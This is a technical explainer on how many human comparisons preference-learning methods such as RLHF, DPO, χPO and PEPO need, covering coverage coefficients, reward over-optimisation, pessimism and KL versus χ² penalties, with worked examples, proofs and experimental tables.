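In the three-response example from the first section, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A competitor that always answers B has a coefficient of 1/0.3, or 3.3. Under a *single-policy* guarantee, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to this figure divided by ε². (The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because a comparison that one side almost always wins gives little information about the size of the gap.)

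An *all-policy* guarantee uses the largest coefficient among all policies the learner might output. In the example, this is 10, for the policy that always answers C. If we add a fourth response that the reference model produces once in a million samples, the competitor's coefficient hardly changes, but the largest coefficient rises to a million, and the number of comparisons needed rises in proportion.

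### An accurate reward model can still mislead

Suppose a reward model is accurate on average for the reference model's responses. Let e(y) be its error on response y, leaving out any constant that it adds to every response. Reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·|e|] ≤ √(C(π)·E_ref[e²]),

where E_π and E_ref are averages over responses from the policy and from the reference model. Accuracy on the reference model's responses therefore carries over to policies with a small coverage coefficient, but not necessarily to others.

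For example, suppose all responses are equally good, and the reward model overrates one of them by 1 and is right about the rest. If the reference model produces that response once in a million samples, the root-mean-square error on its responses is only 0.001. If training raises the response's probability to one half, the average error becomes 0.5 and C(π) is 250,000. But as in the previous section, the KL penalty at β = 0.05 is only 0.31 units of reward, less than the 0.5 the policy gains from the error. At the exact optimum, the policy produces the overrated response 99.8% of the time.

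*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in RLHF to this mismatch between the starting model's responses and those of the later policy. According to its analysis, standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data. Unlimited data would remove random error, so the remaining error presumably comes from a reward model that can't fit every response at once. Such a reward model fits the starting model's common responses best, but the later policy may rarely produce them.

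Real models have very large coefficients. KL(π‖π_ref) is at most log C(π), so the KL of 45 that Song and colleagues measured after DPO on their smaller Pythia model implies a coefficient of at least 3 × 10¹⁹. If a model had to learn each response's reward separately, no dataset would be large enough. Preference learning works because models generalise from one response to similar ones. Bounds that treat every response separately are therefore a poor guide to how many comparisons a real model needs, but they help explain which methods are vulnerable.

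### The cost of treating an estimate as exact

Let V̂(π) be the expected learned reward of a policy. The learned policy π̂ falls short of a competitor π_c by

V(π_c) − V(π̂) = [V(π_c) − V̂(π_c)] + [V̂(π_c) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

If π̂ maximises the estimate, the middle bracket is never positive. The other two brackets are the amount by which the estimate undervalues the competitor, which C(π_c) limits, and the amount by which it overvalues π̂, which C(π̂) limits. We don't know in advance which policy will have the highest estimate, and maximising the estimate tends to select policies that it overvalues, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst-covered policy the learner might choose.

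Barla and colleagues illustrate this with two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but much more uncertain estimated reward. They argue that RLHF and DPO both maximise the estimate as if it were exact.

*Pessimism* replaces each estimate with a cautious one that is lower where there are few data. If the cautious estimate is, with high probability, no higher than the truth, it doesn't overvalue π̂. Only the error on the competitor remains, so single-policy coverage is enough.

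*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the difference can be large. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and compares the policy that maximises the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward with a pessimistic policy. Its example has four responses and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

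| | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Response 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives information about the first feature. Response 2 is much worse than response 3, but it still wins 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. When it wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy picks response 1 or 2 instead of response 4, losing at least 1 unit of reward. The average shortfall over all outcomes is at least 0.1 for every n.

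The pessimistic method scores each policy using the weights that rate it lowest among those reasonably consistent with the data. The first weight is very uncertain, so responses 1 and 2 get low scores. Response 4 differs from response 3 only in the second feature, whose weight can be estimated precisely from the other comparisons. The data therefore cover response 4 well, although no judge compared it with anything. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

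The example is somewhat artificial because only one comparison bears on the first feature, however large n becomes. If a fixed share of the data bore on it, maximum likelihood would eventually get its weight right. Pessimism also has limits. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their pessimistic one by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a coverage-dependent worst-case lower bound for every method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, including DPO.

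The maximum-likelihood policy in this example has no KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty in ordinary RLHF may act as a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Later work tested that suggestion.

### DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without all-policy coverage, even when its implicit rewards (β times the log-ratios) are almost exactly right for the reference model's responses. They define coverage by the largest value of π/π_ref instead of its average, and judge policies by the RLHF objective, which includes the KL penalty.

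Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference model produces only two of them, each with probability one half. Suppose these two are equally good. A policy with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 has the same DPO loss as the reference model, and at β = 0.1 its implicit rewards for the first two responses are within about 0.001 of their true values. But the reference model never produces the third response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

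The result is less dramatic for real language models, because they give every response some probability. If the reference model produced the third response once in a billion samples, the KL divergence would be only 0.15 nats. The proof shows that accuracy on the data can't guarantee a good DPO policy, but not that the damage is usually large.

Song and colleagues also prove that all-policy coverage is sufficient for DPO if the implicit rewards are accurate on the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that this condition can fail when the network cannot represent the right policy. In its example with unlimited comparisons, DPO can learn the desired behaviour or the opposite, depending on how often each pair of responses appears.

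RLHF needs less coverage than DPO because its penalty applies to the policy's own responses. The data need to cover only policies within the KL limit from the previous section, which is 2R/β when learned rewards lie between −R and R. If the learned reward were unbounded, the DPO counterexample would apply to RLHF too. Developers can easily bound the reward by clipping or normalising the reward model's scores, but DPO has no separate scores to clip.

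This advantage may be small in practice. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 40 nats, which would allow a policy to always give a response that has probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference policy. Even a much tighter limit would let individual responses become far more likely, as in the constructions by Kwa and colleagues. Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF because the KL penalty is too weak to induce pessimism.

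Their experiments fit the view that controlling KL on fresh samples helps. Besides testing summarisation, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 after length adjustment, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. HyPO's summaries still had lower win rates than those published for PPO, so the KL penalty probably doesn't explain all of RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

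### One safe response and two rare ones

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the KL penalty fails even though the data cover a good competitor well. It has one prompt, n comparisons and four responses. Two of the responses are rare, each with a reference probability of 1/(2n). With n = 10, the numbers are:

| | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
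| Rare and good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The learner has only two candidate reward functions, each with a different rare response as the good one. Ten comparisons contain 20 sampled responses, so the chance that neither rare response appears is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In that case, both functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

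No method could reliably find the good rare response from only ten comparisons, because a policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of 20. But the policy that always gives the safe response has a coefficient of 2 and earns 0.5, so we can reasonably expect a method to earn close to 0.5.

In this setting, DPO outputs the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective for the learned reward, as would RLHF with a perfect optimiser. The table shows the result at several values of β. The last two columns give the true expected reward when the learner picks the wrong function and when it picks the right one.

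| β | Rare and bad | Safe | Common and bad | True reward, wrong function | True reward, right function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 6% | 0.03% | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 62% | 18% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 10% | 58% | 28% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Reference model | 5% | 50% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At β = 0.1, the policy gives the bad rare response 94% of the time and the safe one 6%, and its reward is a tenth of the reference model's. Even at β = 0.2, the safe response is less likely than it was before training.

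Under the reference model, the safe response is 10 times as likely as the bad rare one. But the learned reward of the rare response is higher by 0.5, which multiplies its relative probability by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is 148, more than enough to make the rare response the likelier one. With n comparisons, the reference model's odds are n to 1, so the safe response remains more likely only if β is above 1/(2·log n). This threshold is 0.22 for ten comparisons and still 0.036 for a million. The random error in a well-covered reward shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/√n, so the rare response requires a far larger β than the well-covered responses do.

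Raising β further introduces bias, because the policy stays too close to the reference model to use what the data did show. The comparisons show that the safe response beats the common bad one, yet at β = 1 the policy still gives the bad one 28% of the time. With ten comparisons, no β brings the true reward above 0.34 when the learner has picked the wrong function, and a large β would lose most of the benefit of picking the right one.

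With more data and only this one prompt, careful tuning of β would solve most of the problem. For 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.11, the same calculation gives the safe response a probability of 98%. To rule out tuning as a solution, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which the reward functions agree and one common response is slightly better than the rest. If β is large enough to be safe on the first prompt, the policy gives this better response at most two-thirds of the time. Lowering β enough to exploit the difference makes the policy fail on the first prompt.

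They prove that, with a probability of at least 6%, DPO's shortfall is then at least of order 1/log n at every β. Halving an error of that order requires squaring the number of comparisons. Their own method, χPO, replaces the KL penalty with a stricter one and achieves an error of order 1/√n, which halves with four times as many comparisons. The result for DPO supports the conjecture by Song and colleagues, at least in the worst case. The proof depends on a learner that resolves ties in the worst possible way, so we can't infer from it how often real reward models make such errors.

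Bias counts against a method here because methods are judged only on true reward. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that when the goal also includes staying close to the reference model, on the order of 1/ε comparisons are enough without pessimism, given a condition on data coverage. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient for that goal.

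### Displacement through extrapolation

At β = 0.2, every response in the dataset loses probability. The common bad response falls from 0.40 to 0.03. The safe response also falls, from 0.50 to 0.44, even though it wins 62% of its comparisons with the common bad one. This likelihood displacement happens because both candidate functions assign a reward of 1 to a response that no judge has seen. Razin and colleagues studied a different cause, overlapping gradients. Here the policy is the exact optimum for the learned reward, so the same thing would happen with any learning rate or optimiser.

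Extrapolation can also help good responses that are missing from the comparisons. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no gradient that directly raises the likelihood of such responses. They can still become more likely if the model generalises correctly from others. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numbers. The true reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. The team generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, the preferred responses lost probability on average while the best response gained it.

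They then removed the shared features, so that comparing two responses gave no information about any others. With 500 responses, half of them absent from the data, DPO raised the average probability of the absent ones even though the data contained no evidence about their quality.

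## Can a more cautious penalty make learning from fixed data safe?

In theory, a more cautious penalty can make learning from fixed data safe if it grows at least as fast as the possible error in the learned reward. That error can grow with the square root of the coverage coefficient C(π), while the KL divergence never exceeds log C(π). Huang and colleagues therefore penalise C(π) itself. Their method, χPO (χ² preference optimization), changes one line of DPO and has a guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage. The constants in the guarantee are far too large for it to be useful for a real language model, so the practical case for χPO depends on experiments, and there are still few of them.

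### A penalty that grows with the ratio

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence of the policy from the reference model is

D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½·E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = (C(π) − 1)/2.

When a response's probability rises from one in a million to one half, the χ² divergence is about 125,000. At β = 0.05, the penalty is then about 6,250 units of reward, compared with 0.31 under KL, and exceeds any plausible error in a reward model. But the penalty for suppressing responses is still small, since removing responses that hold half of the reference model's probability gives a χ² divergence of only 0.5.

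χPO uses the sum of the two divergences as its penalty. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that log z is the log-ratio. At the optimum, each response's reward equals β·(z + log z) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when we compare two responses, as it did for DPO, and the loss becomes

L_χPO = −log σ(β·[φ(z+) − φ(z−)]), where φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses the same loss with φ(z) = log z, except that χPO also clips the difference inside σ to twice the range of the rewards. χPO needs the logarithm because the optimum under a pure χ² penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. Any positive weight on the KL part prevents this.

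The extra z puts a much lower limit on how far a response can rise. Suppose the rewards span a range R. At the optimum, z increases with reward, so the response with the lowest reward has the smallest ratio. That ratio is at most 1, since otherwise the probabilities would sum to more than one, so its φ is also at most 1. Every other response's φ is higher by at most R/β. For a response with z above 1, log z is positive, and therefore

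z ≤ 1 + R/β.

With KL alone, the same argument limits only log z to R/β, so z can be as large as exp(R/β). For R = 1, the limits are:

| β | Largest ratio with KL alone | Largest ratio with χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

The χPO loss depends on the size of the two ratios as well as the margin between them. For a pair with z+ = 2 and z− = 0.5 at β = 0.1, making both responses a thousand times less likely leaves the DPO loss at 0.63 but raises the χPO loss from 0.56 to 0.63. In the gradient, χPO multiplies the push on each response by 1 + z, which at the original ratios is 3 for the preferred response and 1.5 for the dispreferred one. Once both ratios are close to zero, both factors are close to 1 and the pushes are nearly as balanced as in DPO. χPO therefore does little to help a preferred response that has already lost most of its probability.

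### The four responses again

In the four-response example from the previous section, a learner with ten comparisons may pick a reward function that overrates the bad rare response. χPO can make the same mistake, but it turns the wrong rewards into a different policy:

| β | Rare and bad | Safe | Common and bad | True reward, wrong function | True reward, right function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
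| 0.05 | 45% | 55% | 0.01% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 72% | 2% | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 70% | 13% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 59% | 28% | 0.33 | 0.39 |

At β = 0.1, χPO gives the bad rare response 26% of the time, compared with 94% for DPO, and the safe response becomes more likely than it was before training.

This caution hurts when the learner happens to pick the right function. χPO then earns 0.62 at β = 0.1, while DPO earns 0.97. If the learner were equally likely to pick either function, χPO would earn 0.49 on average and DPO 0.50. With so little data, pessimism protects against bad luck but doesn't improve the average result.

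With more data, χPO has a clearer advantage. At 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.01, it gives the safe response 99.8% of the time even with the wrong function. DPO needs a β of about 0.11 to do nearly as well. But on the second prompt of the full construction, DPO with that β raises the probability of the slightly better response only from 50% to 58%, while χPO at β = 0.01 raises it to 90%. So β = 0.01 works on both prompts for χPO, but no single β does for DPO.

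### The guarantee

Let s be the average squared error of the learned reward differences on pairs of responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to constant factors, χPO's policy π̂ falls short of any competitor π_c by at most

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ √(C·s) + β·C + s/β,

where C is the competitor's coverage coefficient. No other policy's coverage appears.

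The proof treats β·φ(z) as the learned reward, just as β·log z is the implicit reward in DPO. χPO's policy maximises this reward minus the penalty. As in the previous section, this leaves only two possible errors. The estimate, now with the penalty subtracted, may undervalue the competitor or overvalue π̂.

For the competitor, the reward error contributes at most √(C·s) and the penalty contributes β·C. For π̂, the reward error contributes up to √(C(π̂)·s), but the penalty subtracts an amount proportional to β·C(π̂). Ignoring constants, the difference √(C(π̂)·s) − β·C(π̂) is never more than s/(4β), however large C(π̂) is.

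DPO's policy also maximises its own implicit reward minus a KL penalty. But that penalty is at most β·log C(π̂), while the reward error can be as large as √(C(π̂)·s), and the gap between them can grow without limit as C(π̂) increases. For example, if s = 0.0001, β = 0.007 and C(π̂) = 10,000, the reward error can be as large as 1. The χ² penalty is then 35, but the KL penalty is at most about 0.06.

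For a competitor with C = 2 and the same s, the bound gives:

| β | √(C·s) | β·C | s/β | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.116 |
| 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.215 |

At β = 0.001, most of the possible loss comes from trusting the learned reward too far, while at β = 0.1 most of it comes from staying too close to the reference model. The best choice is β = √(s/C), which makes all three terms equal. Since s shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

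A developer doesn't know C, because it depends on which good policy the data cover. Setting β = √s doesn't require knowing C, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C. This hardly matters when C = 2, but when C = 100 it raises the total from 0.30 to 1.11.

The larger obstacle is the size of s. In the theorem, s is of order V²·e⁴ᴿ·log(N/δ)/n, where R is the range of the true rewards, V limits the differences between implicit rewards, N is the number of policies that the network can represent, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If R = 1, V = 2, C = 2 and δ = 0.05, and there are only two candidate policies, the bound with the explicit constants from the proof drops below 1, the largest possible shortfall, only after roughly 10 million comparisons. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, it takes more than 10¹⁶ comparisons. Increasing R by 1 multiplies these numbers by at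 least 55.

Counting every possible setting of the parameters is a crude way to measure what a network can learn, and real models need far fewer examples than such counts imply. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to decide how much data to collect or which β to use. The theorem is more useful for comparing methods, because DPO provably has no such guarantee at any β.

The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the exact optimum and that the responses in the data came from the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with a slightly smoothed χ² penalty. That result doesn't depend on V, because developers can clip the scores from a separate reward model.

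### A test on summaries

To test χPO, Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries of 512 posts with reference summaries from the dataset. The win rates are averages over three runs:

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
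| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At β = 0.05 and one epoch, a standard setting for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO is less sensitive to a poor choice of β or too much training. At β = 0.005, DPO had already collapsed after one epoch, while χPO still won about half of its comparisons after four. But χPO also over-optimised, and its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8.5 points between the first and fourth epochs. This is odd because the larger β should have been safer.

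The method in the experiment also differs from the one in the theorem. The ratio z for a whole response can be enormous, which sometimes made training unstable. The researchers therefore capped very large values, replaced z with z^α, and tried two values of α (1/4 and 1) and two weights on the logarithm. For five of the six rows in the table they used α = 1/4, a weaker penalty than χ². According to Huang and colleagues, such penalties have similar guarantees, but the error shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. DPO has no equivalent settings to tune, so χPO had somewhat more opportunity to find a good configuration.

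This result comes from one small model on one task. Nguyen and colleagues also saw no decline with χPO in a 3-billion-parameter model, but they too trained on Reddit summaries.

### A guarantee for adding a supervised term

Another cautious approach is to keep the DPO loss and add a term that rewards imitation. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of why this should help. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain one comparison, in which A is preferred to B. As in the argument by Fisch and colleagues, the DPO loss doesn't determine A's final probability, so training may end with A and C each at probability 0.5, which would lower the expected reward from 0.675 to 0.5. With an added term that rewards a high log π(A), the only solution is a policy that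 always answers A.

The theory behind the term begins with a game against an adversary. For each policy, the adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst, but pays for fitting the comparisons badly. The learner then chooses the policy that does best in this worst case:

max over π, min over r, of α·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r).

Here L(r) is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, α sets the strength of the adversary, and "base" is a baseline policy that the data cover well, such as the source of the preferred responses. A policy that relies on a poorly supported reward does badly, because the adversary can lower that reward without raising L(r) much. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the resulting policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and depends only on how well the data cover the competitor and the baseline.

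Nobody can solve this game directly for a language model, so the next step is to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed r, the best policy is then the familiar RLHF optimum π_r. Substituting it turns the bracket into −β·E_base[log(π_r/π_ref)], and the whole objective becomes

L_DPO − αβ·E_base[log π(y|x)], up to a constant.

With the preferred responses as the baseline, the second part is the same supervised term that stopped displacement in the refusal experiment.

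The swap is valid only under a condition close to convexity, which roughly means that if the learner can learn two reward functions, it can also learn any mixture of them. Rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features satisfy this. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any single network of that size.

The four-response example shows why the condition matters. The two candidate reward functions that tie on the data also give the supervised term the same value, because switching from one to the other only swaps the probabilities of the two rare responses. The term therefore can't break the tie at any weight, and the learner may still end up with DPO's policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the second prompt included, their lower bound for DPO also holds for every weight on the supervised term.

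Now suppose the loss function stays the same, but the learner can also use the average of the two functions, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. This average fits the comparisons equally well and has a lower combined loss. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the safe response 83% of the time and earns 0.50, as much as the safe response alone.

A real network can represent far more than two reward functions, and it may approximate the required averages closely enough. The counterexample rules out a guarantee that holds for every class of models, but it gives no reason to think that supervised terms usually fail.

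### When the source of the responses is unknown

χPO measures uncertainty by how rare a response is under the reference model. This makes sense only if that model, or a similar one, wrote the responses in the dataset. In UltraFeedback, other models wrote them, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to outside developers.

Barla and colleagues show how χPO can fail as a result. Their test has three responses, and the best has an average reward of 1.5, against 1 for the others. The data source produces the best response 93% of the time, so the comparisons contain plenty of evidence about it. But the reference model produces it only once in 4,000 samples, so χPO treats it as if there were little evidence about it and avoids it. At the β of 0.001 used in the test, the limit on z would hold the best response's probability to about 12% even if every reward estimate were exact.

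Their own method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. It splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, with a loss that differs from DPO's only by a small shift towards smaller margins. It then makes the probability of each response proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns it, after a correction for each prompt.

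Suppose three policies give a sound response probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and an odd one 0.4, 0.02 and 0.01. The minimums are 0.6 and 0.01, so if we ignore the correction and all other responses, the ensemble gives the odd response less than 2% of the time. A simple average of the three policies would give it 14% of the time. The policies tend to agree on a response when many comparisons bear on it, so taking the minimum lowers its probability only slightly. With few comparisons, the estimates differ more by chance and the minimum is low.

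Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage, without knowing the data source or the competitor's coefficient. The proof covers the tabular case, in which the learner estimates every response to every prompt separately. If there are X prompts and A possible responses, the shortfall under the RLHF objective is at most of order

√(C·eᴿ·X·A²/n), ignoring logarithms.

A is enormous for a language model, so this bound is even less usable than χPO's. It also requires an impractically large ensemble. For one prompt, 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 32 policies. In a test with 20 responses, however, three policies worked best, because each additional policy leaves less data for the others.

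The language-model experiments used two to four policies, each a small set of added weights on a shared model. Training on UltraFeedback gave these win rates against the model from before preference training:

| | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Each figure comes from that method's best epoch, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. PEPO's win rate levelled off over further epochs if the ensemble was large enough, while DPO's fell. PEPO leads by more than the sampling error, but each model was trained with only one random seed. The supervised term may be at a disadvantage here because it trained the model to imitate both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, to approximate the data source.

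PEPO moves some of the computation from training to generating responses. The exact method draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree. The policies agreed less as training continued, and answering the 805 benchmark prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 processor. The figures in the table come from a faster approximation, which takes the minimum at every token and needed about 1.25 hours. Neither version produces a single model that a developer could train further.

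The policies in the ensemble also start from the same model, so they may share an error that no comparison corrects, and their agreement would then give false confidence. Barla and colleagues say it is an open problem to find a method like DPO that works for general networks, needs only single-policy coverage and doesn't require knowledge of the data source.

### Preferences that no reward can describe

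All of these guarantees assume the Bradley–Terry formula, under which every response has a fixed reward. Real judgements can be cyclic, with A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No set of rewards can produce this pattern, so the goal has to change. A common choice is the *minimax winner*, a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. For a perfect three-way cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time.

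Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for this goal. They construct two cases in which the data cover a minimax winner well, with no response more than twice as likely under the winner as under the data source. Yet for any learning method and any number of comparisons, in at least one of the two cases some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

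A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain only responses A and B, in equal numbers, and the comparisons show that they are evenly matched. A third response, C, never appears. In one possible world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B. In the other, A and B swap roles. Always answering A is unbeatable in the first world, and always answering B is unbeatable in the second, but the data look the same in both. The learner's safest choice is to give each response a third of the time, and even then some opponent wins 58% of comparisons.

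This could not happen under the Bradley–Terry formula. If A and B are evenly matched, they have equal rewards, so C must do equally well against both. Without that link, we can call a policy safe only if we know how it does against every serious opponent, including those missing from the data.

A weaker guarantee is still possible. Huang and colleagues extend χPO to general preferences by fitting a model of the preferences and then repeatedly improving the policy against its own earlier versions. This works if, whatever policy the learner ends up with, the data cover some opponent that is nearly the strongest against it. This condition is stricter than single-policy coverage but doesn't require the data to cover every policy.

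## How many comparisons are needed when staying close is part of the goal?

With good data coverage, on the order of 1/(βε) comparisons can be enough. The aim is then to come within ε of the highest possible value of the regularised objective,

J(π) = V(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

for a β fixed in advance. The guarantee for χPO in the previous section counts only true reward, V, and needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Under J, a small error in the learned reward costs much less. The saving disappears if only true reward matters, because β then has to shrink along with ε.

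The right measure of a policy depends on why the KL penalty is there. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, treat staying close to the reference policy as part of the goal, because it preserves variety and fidelity that the reward doesn't measure. For example, a policy that only maximised a safety reward would tend to refuse everything. If the penalty is there only to guard against errors in the reward, true reward is the better measure.

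### Why small errors cost so little

Without a penalty, a learner that misjudges which of two responses is better always picks the worse one and loses the whole difference in reward. With a penalty, the policy hedges. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probabilities, A is better by d, and the learner believes that B is better by d. The best policy gives A with probability σ(d/β), and the learned policy gives it with probability σ(−d/β). By the identity in the first section, the learned policy falls short by β·KL(π̂‖π_opt), which here equals

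d·tanh(d/(2β)).

This is about d²/(2β) if d is well below β, and about d if it is well above.

| d | Shortfall with no penalty | Shortfall at β = 0.01 | Shortfall at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.0001 |

At β = 0.5, halving the error d divides the shortfall by four. It halves the probability that moves to the wrong response, which depends on d/β, and also halves the reward lost per unit of probability moved, which depends on d.

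Estimating a reward difference to within d takes on the order of 1/d² comparisons. Without a KL penalty, reducing the shortfall to 0.01 requires d = 0.01, or about 10,000 comparisons if we ignore constants. With a penalty of β = 0.5, d can be 0.1, which takes only about 100. In general, the penalty allows d to be as large as √(2βε) for a shortfall of ε, so the number of comparisons needed is of order 1/(βε).

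The same holds for any number of responses. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward r̂, and let π̂ be the exact optimum for r̂. The shortfall is then

E_π̂[r̂ − r] − E_opt[r̂ − r] − β·k, where k = KL(π_opt‖π̂)

and E_opt is the average over the best policy's responses. The first two terms measure how much more the learner overrates its own policy than the best one. Their difference is at most e·√(2k), because policies that are close to each other have similar average errors. And e·√(2k) − β·k is never more than e²/(2β), whatever the value of k. Geometrically, J has a rounded peak, so a small step away from the top loses little height.

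Some of the saving comes from an easier goal. At β = 0.5 and d = 0.1, even the best policy gives A only 55% of the time. With a large enough β, no data are needed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the untrained reference model falls short by at most 1/(8β), or 0.025 at β = 5. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves a similar limit for tasks with many steps.

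### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Xiong and colleagues gave the first rigorous analysis of preference learning under this objective. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they offer two pessimistic methods. The first lowers each response's estimated reward according to how uncertain that estimate is, and developers can use the lowered rewards in ordinary RLHF. The second lowers a whole policy's estimated value according to how uncertain its average features are. If the second method measures that uncertainty relative to the reference model, the learned policy is, with high probability, no worse than the reference model under J, however poor the coverage.

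When the data cover the competitor policy π_c, both error bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. The first method's bound also includes the term −β·KL(π_c‖π̂), which lowers the bound, but Xiong and colleagues did not use it to improve the rate.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to prove the 1/ε rate for this problem. They show that the shortfall is at most

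(1/β)·E_mid[(r̂ − r)²],

where "mid" is the optimal policy for some reward function between r and r̂. This policy causes a difficulty, because nobody has sampled from it and it may favour responses that the data barely cover.

They solve this by collecting comparisons in two stages. The first stage uses responses from the reference model and needs about D²/β² comparisons, where D² is a coverage coefficient. It limits the ratio of the fitted reward's squared error on any one response to its average squared error on the reference model's responses. This stage brings the error on every response below β. The resulting policy then gives every response at least 1/e⁴ (about 1/55) of the probability that the "mid" policy gives it, so responses sampled from the new policy cover the "mid" policy well. In the second stage, they collect about 1/(βε) comparisons on those sampled responses and refit the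 reward to all the data.

Suppose β = 0.1, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each stage of the two-stage method needs 10,000 comparisons. With a fixed dataset of responses from the reference model alone, the bound is D²/(βε), or a million comparisons. The fixed-data bound is larger because it is multiplied by the coverage term, D², which the two-stage bound only adds.

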